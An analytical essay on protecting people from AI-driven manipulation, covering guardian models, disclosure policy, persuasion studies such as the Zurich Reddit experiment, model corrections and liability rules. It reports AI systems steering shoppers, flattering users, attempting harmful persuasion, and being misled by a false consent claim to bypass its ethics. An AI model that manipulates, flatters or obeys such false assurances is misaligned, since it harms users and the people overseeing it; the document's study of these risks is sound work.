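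Even without an attacker, a guardian can learn to flatter its owner if its developers train it on users' ratings of its warnings. Someone may be grateful for a warning about an article that attacks their political party, but annoyed by one about an article that praises it. The guardian would learn to criticise what its owner already dislikes and let the rest through. Its owner would feel well protected while becoming easier for their own side to manipulate.

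The guardian's maker has its own interests. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which a shopping assistant promoted sponsored products. Fewer than one in four shoppers noticed the steering, and labelling the products as sponsored made no significant difference. A company that supplied both the shopping assistant and the guardian would have an obvious reason not to warn shoppers. Anderson saw a similar danger in operating systems. As long as the manufacturer maintained the software, the Air Force could not guarantee that nobody had added a hidden route around the controls. A guardian that gets regular updates has the same problem, because its maker can use any update to change what it warns about.

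A guardian that millions of people use is also a monoculture, so its mistakes can do harm even when nobody attacks it. If it wrongly treats a true warning about a medicine as a scare story, it may turn all its users away from that warning on the same day.

### Several guardians or smaller ones

Using several guardians would reduce these risks if their errors were independent. The guardian in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment missed about 13% of the scripted tricks and flagged about 23% of the other replies. If a user had three such guardians and saw a warning only when at least two agreed, the miss rate would fall to about 5% and the false-alarm rate to about 13%. If one guardian's warning were enough, they would miss only 0.2% of the tricks but interrupt more than half of the replies without tricks.

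Real guardians' errors probably wouldn't be independent. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tried nine models before choosing one, and eight of them raised false alarms more often than they missed tricks. The worst wrongly flagged 54 of about 60 honest replies. If three guardians tend to flag the same harmless phrases, a majority vote among them will often produce a false alarm. Guardians from different companies would at least be unlikely to share a commercial reason for staying silent.

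Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend that the guardian be separate from the chatbot it watches and run on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Outsiders could then test it, and people could eventually run it on their own devices without sending private conversations to another company. The version in the experiment ran on the researchers' server. Attackers could also download the model and test their drafts on it. For most people the privacy and outside testing are probably worth that risk, because a determined attacker can usually experiment on a closed guardian too.

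Smaller tools come closer to Anderson's demands. A program that puts two hotels' prices and ratings side by side needs no definition of manipulation. It would have shown the people planning a trip to Paris that the chatbot was recommending the worse and more expensive hotel. Others could check whether a caller's number belongs to the bank, or count how often an assistant recommends its maker's products. Engineers can test such programs thoroughly and may be able to prove that some work.

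A large model can still help without being part of the trusted base if something simpler checks its work. Mathematicians can accept a proof that an AI wrote without trusting the AI, because a much smaller program checks every step. Similarly, a guardian that disputes a claim could supply an exact quotation from a medical journal, and a short program could confirm that the journal contains those words. An injected instruction might stop the guardian from raising the dispute, but the program would still reject an invented quotation.

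The reader would still have to judge whether the journal was right and whether the guardian had left out something important. These tools suit claims about prices, identities and sources, which cover most fraud and a good deal of political persuasion. They would do little against Wei Dai's patient attacker, whose quotations could all be genuine. No existing program can check whether a moral argument is sound, so an owner who heeded a guardian's warning against one would be trusting the guardian's judgement over the attacker's.

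## Testing people for weaknesses and publishing what is found

A guardian's owner would do well to have somebody attack it and report which attacks succeed before relying on its judgement. Engineers call this *red-teaming*, and they do it to find weaknesses in their own systems before others do. *Disclosure* means telling others about a vulnerability, either privately to whoever can fix it or publicly.

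If an outside researcher had found the badly ordered check in Microsoft's web server, they could have told Microsoft, which had the code and the engineers to repair it. A company that expects a flaw to stay secret may prefer to have its engineers work on something else, so the usual 90-day limit before publication gives it a reason to fix it.

Suppose a psychologist finds an argument that misleads nearly everyone. No company can fix this weakness in people, so a 90-day deadline would only set the date when attackers learn the argument. Whether to publish it then depends on whether the knowledge would help attackers or their targets more.

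### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework for this decision grew out of a dispute about GPT-2, an early text generator. In February 2019 its maker, OpenAI, held back the largest versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built their own version to show that secrecy was futile, and one of them objected that researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison with software needed checking before anyone relied on it.

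Shevlane and Dafoe first consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from one another. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and advise researchers to choose the policy they would want their whole field to follow.

Publication also helps attackers only if they can use what they read. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money and expertise. Publication helps most the attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of skill, who can apply an idea but could not have come up with it themselves.

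How much publishing a weakness helps defenders depends largely on whether a fix exists. In the 1960s, a published blueprint for a uranium centrifuge would have helped a country build a bomb, but it would not have helped anyone build a better bunker. If there is a fix, it also has to reach everyone who needs it, which is easy when the fix is to a website but hard when people have to replace locks or change habits.

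A rough calculation combines these factors. Let *q* be the share of capable attackers who would have a technique even if nobody published it. Let *r* be the fraction by which a defence reduces the technique's success, and *s* the share of attacks that the defence covers. If publication gives the technique to every capable attacker, and the defence exists only if somebody publishes, then publishing reduces harm when

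1 − r·s < q

If a patch blocks 90% of attacks, publishing the software flaw is worthwhile if more than 10% of attackers would have found it anyway. If a warning halves a persuasion technique's effect in 20% of attacks, publishing the technique is worthwhile only if more than 90% of attackers would have had it anyway.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that social systems are hard to patch. They consider only security, but publication also advances science and shows outsiders what laboratories are doing, which may justify some added risk.

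### A flaw, a finding and a recipe

Publishing a software flaw after its maker has released a patch mostly helps the people who run the software. This no longer holds if nobody writes the patch, as has happened so far with most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects. Nor does it hold if the researcher publishes working attack code, because people with almost no skill can then exploit the flaw on any machine that hasn't been updated.

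Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuades best when it supplies plenty of facts. Anyone can apply this finding by adding a sentence to a chatbot's instructions, so publishing it may help small campaigns that have never tested their messages. Large campaigns could have discovered it by trial and error. Defenders can't patch people's willingness to listen to evidence, but developers learned from the finding that they should check the accuracy of their models' claims. Teachers can also build inoculation lessons around published techniques.

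Publishing that finding probably did more good than harm, because it was easy to discover. The same would not be true of a surprising technique that worked far better than known ones, and as well for falsehoods as for truths. The balance could also change if somebody found a reliable way to make people listen. Tadepalli sees no evidence that AI's persuasive power in experiments has carried over to the outside world, so for now a better argument may be of little use to an attacker without an audience.

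Publishing a recipe for training a more persuasive model is riskier. One precedent is Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington built to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. They published the code for building the model and its dataset. At first, researchers had to request the larger trained versions by email, but several months later anyone could download them.

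A recipe like this mainly helps groups that have engineers and computers but lack the original idea, while a finished model also helps those who can't afford to train one. Defenders get help with detection, but attackers can use a detector too. When Grover's makers discarded the articles their detector recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless they trained the detector on many of them.

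Detection is also less useful against persuasion, since labelling a message as AI-written does almost nothing to make it less persuasive. Publishing a method for building a persuasive model would therefore probably help attackers more than defenders. Publication would do little harm if people could get the same result by prompting an ordinary model, and it might do good if developers could reverse the method to make their models less manipulative. A research team can also publish its general finding and share the code and trained model only with other researchers.

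### Testing models on volunteers

Measuring how well a model persuades people is harder than measuring how well it hacks computers. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (Linch, 2026) argues that AI's persuasive abilities are much less well understood than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics.

Google DeepMind ran one of the most detailed tests by a developer. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a public policy, divided money between two investment funds or chose between two food supplements. They then either discussed the choice with a model that had a hidden goal or read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they could back their choice with part of a small bonus, for example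 by giving some up for a trial of the supplement. The funds and supplements were invented, and the researchers explained the deception at the end.

Some participants talked to a model told to use specific tricks, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Others talked to a model given only the hidden goal and told not to deceive. In the policy conversations, at least one trick appeared in 30.3% of the first model's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Yet the first model was often no better at changing what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less success, perhaps because the model used them more on people who were already resisting.

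The number of tricks a model uses is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Results from one setting are also a poor guide to results in another. Compared with the cards, the model did best in finance and worst in health. Results from India differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Small tests can be falsely reassuring. Google's earlier safety report on Gemini 3 Pro said the model manipulated more readily than its predecessors, but that there was no evidence it did so more effectively. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since the previous model. The test had too few participants to show whether the increase was real.

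Google DeepMind (2026) has based tests of its models on these experiments. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory danger threshold for models that can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google argues against very costly measures to stop thieves from copying such a model, partly because it considers "social defenses" viable. That seems optimistic if these defenses are lessons and labels, but more reasonable if they are payment checks and delays.

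In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework for severe risks. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might no longer be treating persuasion as a core risk.

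### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on people who did not know they were in an experiment, to avoid the problem that volunteers know they are being watched. The researchers chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them.

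The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For each post, AI models wrote 16 replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. An account posing as a person then posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. For some posts, a model first guessed the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. For others, the researchers generated the replies with a model they had trained on comments that had won deltas.

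Personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time and replies without personal information 17%, so personal information again made little difference. Replies from the model specially trained to be more persuasive won one only 9% of the time. Comments by ordinary users won one 3% of the time.

The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomly chose which kind of AI reply a post would get, but they didn't randomly assign posts to AI or human commenters. Many users probably put in less effort than a system that picked the best of 16 drafts. The results also leave out 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted, which could have distorted the rates. A delta shows that an author reported changing their mind, but not that the change lasted.

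The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. By then AI had written 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

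The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. But its advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The committee now plans to conduct stricter reviews and consult online communities before such experiments.

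Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell, said it had damaged the forum because members could no longer be sure they were arguing with people. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers must inform participants of the risks even when the risks are low.

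The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing such important findings would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. Withholding the findings probably kept little from attackers, because the draft had already circulated and its method relied on widely available models.

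The critics are right about consent. Red-teamers attack systems that they own or have permission to attack, and a company that sends fake phishing emails at least tests its own staff. The Zurich team did not have permission from the users or from Reddit. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, so a future team could ask members to agree to an unannounced test sometime in the next year. Those who agreed might be more alert than usual, but probably less so than people in a laboratory.

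The experiment did lead to one repair. According to the draft, forum users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. But Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports a spokesperson's statement that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public and had since improved its automatic detection. That may make it harder for future fake accounts to reach users, but it did not make the users harder to persuade.

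### Simulated people

To avoid experimenting on unwitting people, evaluators could also test models on simulated people, as the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt suggests in *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (jsteinhardt, 2026). Large studies of real volunteers would check the simulations and measure long-term effects. An evaluator could then put every new model through the same thousand conversations before release without exposing anyone to manipulation.

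One objection is that a good simulation of how AI affects people would also be useful for practising manipulation. A developer could train a model against the simulated people, keep whatever changed their minds, and use the model on real people.

Steinhardt accepts that this is a danger but thinks evaluators would benefit more than manipulators. A simulated person used to test short-term behaviour only has to be realistic enough that the model treats it like a real one. An unscrupulous company with millions of users could already experiment on them, so a simulation would add little. Evaluators have few users or none, and they need to compare different models under identical conditions.

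The reply is convincing for large chatbot companies but less so for other attackers. A criminal group or a small propaganda agency may have no users to practise on either, which puts it in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. Evaluators could reduce this risk by keeping the simulation on their own computers and publishing only the scores.

Simulations may not yet be realistic enough even for Steinhardt's purpose. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the model used manipulative tricks more often in computer-generated conversations than with real people. Evaluators could still rank models correctly if this difference were the same for every model, but nobody knows whether it is.

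### Letting AI search for new tricks

Some AI safety researchers have discussed using AI to find methods of manipulation that people haven't thought of. Developers would train one model to persuade volunteers of both true and false statements. A second model would study the conversations in which people came to believe something false, and describe the technique in terms that humans could check. A third would learn to detect the technique. The developers would release only the detector and train their public models not to use the technique.

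This approach partly avoids the problem of defining manipulation, because the developers know which statements are false. If a technique appears equally often in arguments for truths and for falsehoods, finding it doesn't help anyone judge whether the conclusion is true. But if it appears three times as often in arguments for falsehoods, and one argument in ten is for a falsehood, then the chance that the conclusion is false rises from 10% to 25% when the detector finds the technique. That is enough reason to check the claim, but not to delete it. Developers can't apply the method to moral questions whose answers nobody knows.

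Critics compare the plan to making viruses more dangerous in order to study them. If the search succeeded, the developers would have tricks that worked on nearly everyone, which a thief or a dishonest employee could steal. People would remain exposed until they had the detector, and training them to resist a trick might reveal how it works. The plan is easier to justify for modest techniques that developers can quickly train their own models to avoid. Before starting, the developers would need to decide what to do if they found something much stronger.

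Ginis and Klein's shared registry would make knowledge of manipulation more widely available. It could include techniques such as overload, in which a campaign floods people with fear and outrage about a few subjects so that they have little attention left for others. Ginis and Klein also want more transparency about systems that write for large audiences, and they want developers to test models for flattery and persuasive power before release.

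Listing familiar tricks would tell attackers little and could help teachers and the makers of detectors. For a powerful new trick, the registry's managers could tell AI developers privately first. Software databases are useful partly because an entry can name the affected versions of a program and the version that fixes the flaw. An entry for a human tendency such as reciprocity would have to list everyone as affected and could not name a fix. Entries about AI models would work better, because they could record which version of a chatbot flatters people who ask for investment advice and which later version stopped.

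### Correcting the persuader

When an AI persuades a person, only the persuader is software. A researcher who finds that a chatbot misleads people can report this to the developer, who can retrain the model, repeat the test and give the corrected version to every user at once.

In August 2025, Kowal and colleagues released a test of whether models will try to persuade people of claims ranging from "cake is better than pie" to "you should join a terrorist group". Leading models nearly always refused direct requests for help with a crime, but many readily tried to talk someone into committing one. Even the most cautious model tried to persuade people in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases.

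By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied with harmful requests to persuade. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The improvements show that developers can correct this behaviour, but not that they did so because of the public test. The test measured only whether models tried to persuade, not whether they succeeded, because trying to convert volunteers to terrorism would be unethical.

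These corrections are easy to copy and test, as a patch should be, but they aren't reliably complete or lasting. The rate at which Gemini Pro models attempted harmful persuasion rose and fell from one release to the next. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly and about 25% of the time when set to reason for longer. Developers would therefore need to repeat the test for every release and setting, much as programmers rerun regression tests.

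Refusing to argue makes sense for terrorism but not for ordinary politics. For politics, a developer could instead require the model's arguments to be accurate, as Costello and colleagues did in their conspiracy experiments.

Correcting models also strengthens the case for publishing what tests find. Suppose 80% of attacks using a technique would go through developers' models, and correcting those models would halve the technique's effect in these attacks. If attackers keep using the corrected models, publication reduces harm when more than 60% of attackers would have had the technique anyway. In the earlier example of a warning, the threshold was 90%.

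Many won't have to, because they can download an open-weight model and alter it. Google warns that releasing a model this way may allow people to remove its safeguards. People who have already downloaded the model get a later patch only if they choose to install it. Owners of web servers want patches, but someone who downloaded a model because it was good at manipulation will keep the old version.

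A hostile operator can also misuse a model that still has its safeguards. 404 Media reports that when the Zurich researchers had a model guess personal details about Reddit users, they falsely told it that the users had given informed consent and that it didn't need to worry about ethics or privacy. The model had no way to check this, though a developer may notice such misuse by reviewing all of an account's activity. A government that trains its own model won't report itself, so researchers who discover that government's methods can do more good by telling the platforms or banks it has to use.

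Commercial incentives are a problem even when the developer is easy to contact. A chatbot may flatter its users because they like flattery and come back for more, so correcting the flaw could cost the company money. Ginis and Klein point out that those who profit from exploiting people have little reason to stop while their targets are unaware of it. The threat of publication puts pressure on a software company because its customers don't want to be hacked. Many users of a flattering chatbot enjoy the flattery, so a report about it might not drive any customers away.

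## Who pays for protection

A company may correct a flattering chatbot that its users enjoy if it has to pay for the harm the chatbot causes. Cash machine fraud shows how much liability can matter. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

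In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson concluded from this contrast that we should expect trouble wherever the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails. A comparison of four countries can't rule out other explanations, but the same pattern appears in many parts of computer security.

### Why people buy too little protection

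An *externality* is a harm or expense that one party's choice imposes on another. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's example of someone who might pay $100 for antivirus software to protect their own computer but is unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals from using that computer to attack Amazon. Persuasion has externalities too. Someone who saves a minute by forwarding a health rumour unchecked can harm a friend who stops taking a medicine because of it.

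Protection also goes unsold when buyers can't judge its quality. Economists call this the *market for lemons*, after the American slang for a bad car. In Anderson's example, 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000 each, but only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will pay the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so buyers learn that only bad cars are for sale, and the price falls to $1,000.

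Software buyers can't easily tell a secure program from an insecure one, so a company that spends more on security may be unable to charge more. People choosing a chatbot have the same problem. They will notice if it is slow, but probably not if its answers slightly favour its maker's commercial interests.

Independent testing could help, but Anderson warns that a lot depends on who pays the tester. Under one international scheme for certifying secure products, manufacturers paid for their own evaluations and shopped around for the most lenient evaluator. Chatbot makers would be tempted to do the same if they paid for their own tests.

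Sometimes everyone's safety depends on whoever makes the least effort. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, calls this the weakest-link case. Suppose two firms share a network, and an attacker who breaks into either can reach both. One firm is willing to spend ten hours a week on security and the other only two. The more careful firm would gain nothing from its extra eight hours, so both will spend two. The more firms share the network, the more likely one of them cares very little about security.

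Groups of friends can have the same weakness. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a collection of the two reporters' prize-winning work, describes how a hacker took over a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account. The hacker then used it to announce that she had made a fortune in cryptocurrency and to invite her friends to join in. A former army officer who had worked with her lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues lost money. Being careful with their own accounts would not have protected them, because they trusted what was posted on hers.

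Varian's model suggests that making one party pay for every loss works badly in weakest-link cases, where security depends on whoever takes the least care. If a bank refunds every loss in full, its customers have no financial reason to be careful, even though the system needs care from both. Varian therefore recommends a *negligence* rule, under which a court sets a reasonable level of effort and only those who fall short of it pay. Where one party's effort can substitute for another's, he would penalise whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

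### The cost of everyone's time

People who give security advice often treat users' effort as free. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who ignore such advice are usually being sensible. He valued the time of 180 million American internet users at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. If each user spent a minute a day checking web addresses for phishing, it would cost $15.9 billion a year. He put the country's annual phishing losses at $60 million, or 33 cents per user, and banks seemed to cover nearly all of that.

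The same reasoning limits how much time any piece of advice is worth. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes each user longer than that to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it prevents every attack.

Advice to be vigilant against AI can easily fail this test. If 250 million American adults spent a minute a day double-checking what AI systems tell them, their time would cost about $22 billion a year at Herley's rate. That is slightly more than all the internet crime losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025, and about 25 times the losses in complaints that involved AI.

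Many victims never complain to the FBI, and losing money is not the only harm, so the comparison understates the value of vigilance. Advice also costs much less to follow if it applies only to risky moments. If each adult made six large or unusual payments a year and spent five minutes confirming each one by phone, the calls would cost about $1.8 billion. They would be worthwhile if they prevented just over a tenth of the $17.7 billion lost to cyber-enabled fraud.

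Herley's argument has a different implication for politics. A voter who spends an hour checking a chatbot's claims about taxes does all the work, but most of the benefit of a better-informed vote goes to other people. Voters may therefore have good personal reasons to check less than would be best for the country, and telling them to be vigilant doesn't change those reasons.

### Whether attention has an owner

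Ginis and Klein think the most fundamental difference between protecting software and protecting minds is that software has owners who will pay to protect it, while human attention does not. Project Glasswing had $100 million in funding and the backing of dozens of organisations. No comparable group of companies loses money when a million people each become slightly more mistaken about vaccines. Investment in defence also depends on somebody being able to detect the harm.

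Computers and minds differ only partly in who pays to protect them. Unpaid volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that Glasswing examined, which is one reason so many of the flaws it found remain unfixed. Some human decisions also have an obvious owner with a reason to pay for protection. Arup, for example, would have paid for a check that prevented the deepfake fraud against it.

But Ginis and Klein are right about most beliefs. People care about holding true beliefs, but they often can't see the damage, and anyone who pays to clean up public debate shares the benefit with everyone who doesn't. The usual remedies are for a government to pay for protection or charge whoever causes the harm.

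### How liability changes a platform's choice

Suppose a platform could screen a scam advert for $2. Refusing the advert would lose $1 of revenue, and running it would do $20 of harm to users. Stopping it costs the platform $3, or 15% of the harm, so the platform will act only if it bears more than that share.

In practice, the platform doesn't know in advance which adverts are scams. If half the adverts it screens are scams, it has to screen two on average to find one. The cost of finding and refusing each scam then rises to $5, and the platform must be made to pay for 25% of the harm before screening is worthwhile. If only one in ten is a scam, the cost is $21, and the platform won't screen even if it has to pay for all the harm. Liability therefore gives it a reason to look for cheaper ways to detect fraud and to concentrate on the most suspicious adverts.

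Internal documents described in the Reuters reports on the Pulitzer Prizes' website suggest how Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has weighed these costs. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. It banned advertisers only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. That threshold makes sense only if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as letting a fraudulent one continue. Meta charged suspected scammers below the threshold more for adverts, which discouraged them but also made up for some of the lost revenue.

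Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. It earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts with a higher legal risk, so the fines would amount to less than two months of that income. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers couldn't take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue.

The documents also show that Meta could reduce such adverts when it tried. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen again to about 16%.

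Meta says the documents give a distorted picture. Its spokesman said the 10% estimate included many legitimate adverts, the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit, and the China team was always temporary. He also said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

### What happened when British banks had to pay

Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most customers who are tricked into sending money to a scammer. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Refunds are compulsory up to £85,000, a limit the regulator cut from £415,000 after industry objections, according to The Paypers.

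The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to find out whether the rule worked. APP stands for "authorised push payment", a payment that the victim approves. Annual losses were about 21%, or £73 million, lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. The share of stolen money that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%.

The five firms where scam money made up the largest share of payments received reduced that share by between 52% and 94%. The five with the smallest shares reduced theirs by at most 23%. The worst firms had the most to lose under the new rule, so this pattern suggests that liability caused much of the fall. But unusually high shares often fall without any intervention, and the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group.

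The regulator had also tried publishing each large bank's fraud figures, which is the natural remedy when customers can't judge quality for themselves. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that customers left the banks that did badly. Publishing scores for how much chatbots manipulate people may be similarly ineffective if it relies on users to act on the scores.

The rule cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for preventing fraud. That leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million, but some criminals may have switched to scams the rule doesn't cover. Losses from scams that send money abroad, which are not covered, rose by £39 million a year. *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), a slide presentation by Frontier Economics, includes this increase and an estimated £18 million fall in losses from scams that victims had not yet reported.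 The result is between a net loss of £4 million and a net gain of £8 million.

UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, is less impressed, pointing out that this kind of fraud rose by 19% in 2025 if we count cases by the date banks close them. Frontier Economics counts them by the date of payment, and its main estimate includes only scams reported within six months. Victims of investment scams can take well over a year to realise what has happened, so many of the cases closed in 2025 probably began before the rule. Counting by payment date is the better way to judge the rule, but it can't yet show whether long-running scams, the ones most like sustained persuasion, have become rarer.

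Critics had also feared that customers who expected refunds would become careless. The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, reports no evidence of reckless behaviour. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims, by value, because the customer had not taken enough care, though some banks said that this standard was hard to apply. But in January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, so most could not have become careless because of it. The objection may look stronger once more people know about refunds.

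UK Finance complains that only banks pay, although most scams start online or by phone. Reuters reports that a British regulator found Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023. If removing one scam advert is cheaper than stopping payments from everyone who responds to it, the platform would bear at least part of the cost under Varian's principle.

### Sharing the cost more widely

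Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, works like a negligence rule. If a bank neglects one of its listed duties, such as sending customers real-time alerts, it pays for the resulting phishing loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company neglected its own, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

Singapore's framework gives everyone a reason to take care, but it covers only victims who give their login details to a fake website. It excludes payments that victims make themselves, as they do in most of the country's reported scams. Phishing losses in Singapore have fallen since early 2025, but the framework was already in force by then, so the fall is weak evidence that it works.

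Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, lets the government require whole industries to take reasonable steps against scams. It applies first to banks, phone companies and some online platforms. Firms that don't comply can face fines of around A$50 million and may have to compensate victims.

European Union negotiators agreed in November 2025 that banks should refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. If an online platform had been told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it, the platform would have to repay the bank for the refund. This gives platforms a reason to act on reports, but much less reason to look for unreported scams. The Australian and European measures are too recent to judge by their results.

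### Suing over words

On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam adverts. The state's Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* that Meta helped scammers design their adverts and find the people most likely to respond. The allegation matters because American law largely protects websites from liability for what other people post, but not for content they help create. According to Horwitz and Paul's *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (2026), Meta calls the case unfounded and says it removed more than 159 million scam adverts in the past year.

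Liability works well for fraud because the theft has an amount and a date, and the victim usually finds out. It is much harder to apply to changed beliefs. If a biased assistant slightly shifts its users' opinions, none of them can prove that it changed their mind, and nobody can say how much money would compensate them.

A court can penalise a company for what it did without calculating each person's loss. The day before Rhode Island sued, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users, mainly about their privacy. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that a jury had found 43,899,720 violations, each with a penalty of up to $5,000. That came to $219 billion before the judge reduced it. The final penalty is about $570 per violation and depends heavily on how the court counts violations and on the judge's discretion.

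The New Mexico case concerned Meta's statements about its own service, which a court can compare with what the company did. The same approach could work against a company that promised an unbiased chatbot while secretly selling influence over its answers. The court would not have to decide which political opinions users should hold.

Cases against AI developers have so far concentrated on visible harm. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general did so in October. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports allegations that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has strong protections for younger users. A court can at least examine a death or an injury, though it may struggle to decide how much a conversation contributed.

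A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That description fits an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer better than a chatbot that changes its own user's mind.

Liability can also make companies too cautious. Suppose a platform earns $1 from an advert and must pay for all $20 of harm if the advert is a scam. Leaving aside the cost of screening, the platform will refuse any advert with more than a 5% chance of being a scam. But if an honest advert is worth $10 in total to the platform, the advertiser and customers, the best threshold for society is about 33%. The platform refuses too many adverts because it bears all the harm from scams but gets only a tenth of the benefit from honest adverts. In Britain, some payments have become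 slower or more difficult since the refund rule, and some firms worry that banks will stop serving riskier customers.

Over-caution would do more damage in politics. A chatbot company that had to pay for misleading voters could protect itself by refusing to discuss elections at all, which would also deprive people of accurate answers. Meta's chief legal officer called the New Mexico case an attempt to impose "a tax on speech", and the company plans to appeal (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The phrase poorly describes a penalty for false statements about privacy, but it would fit a law that charged companies whenever their chatbots changed someone's political views.

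A negligence rule for chatbots could avoid some of this danger. The law could require developers to test each new model for flattery and hidden bias, correct serious problems and keep records, and it could penalise those who didn't. A user would not have to prove that a conversation had changed their mind. But regulators would still have to decide how much flattery or bias counts as serious, and companies and political parties would press them to set the limit in their own favour.
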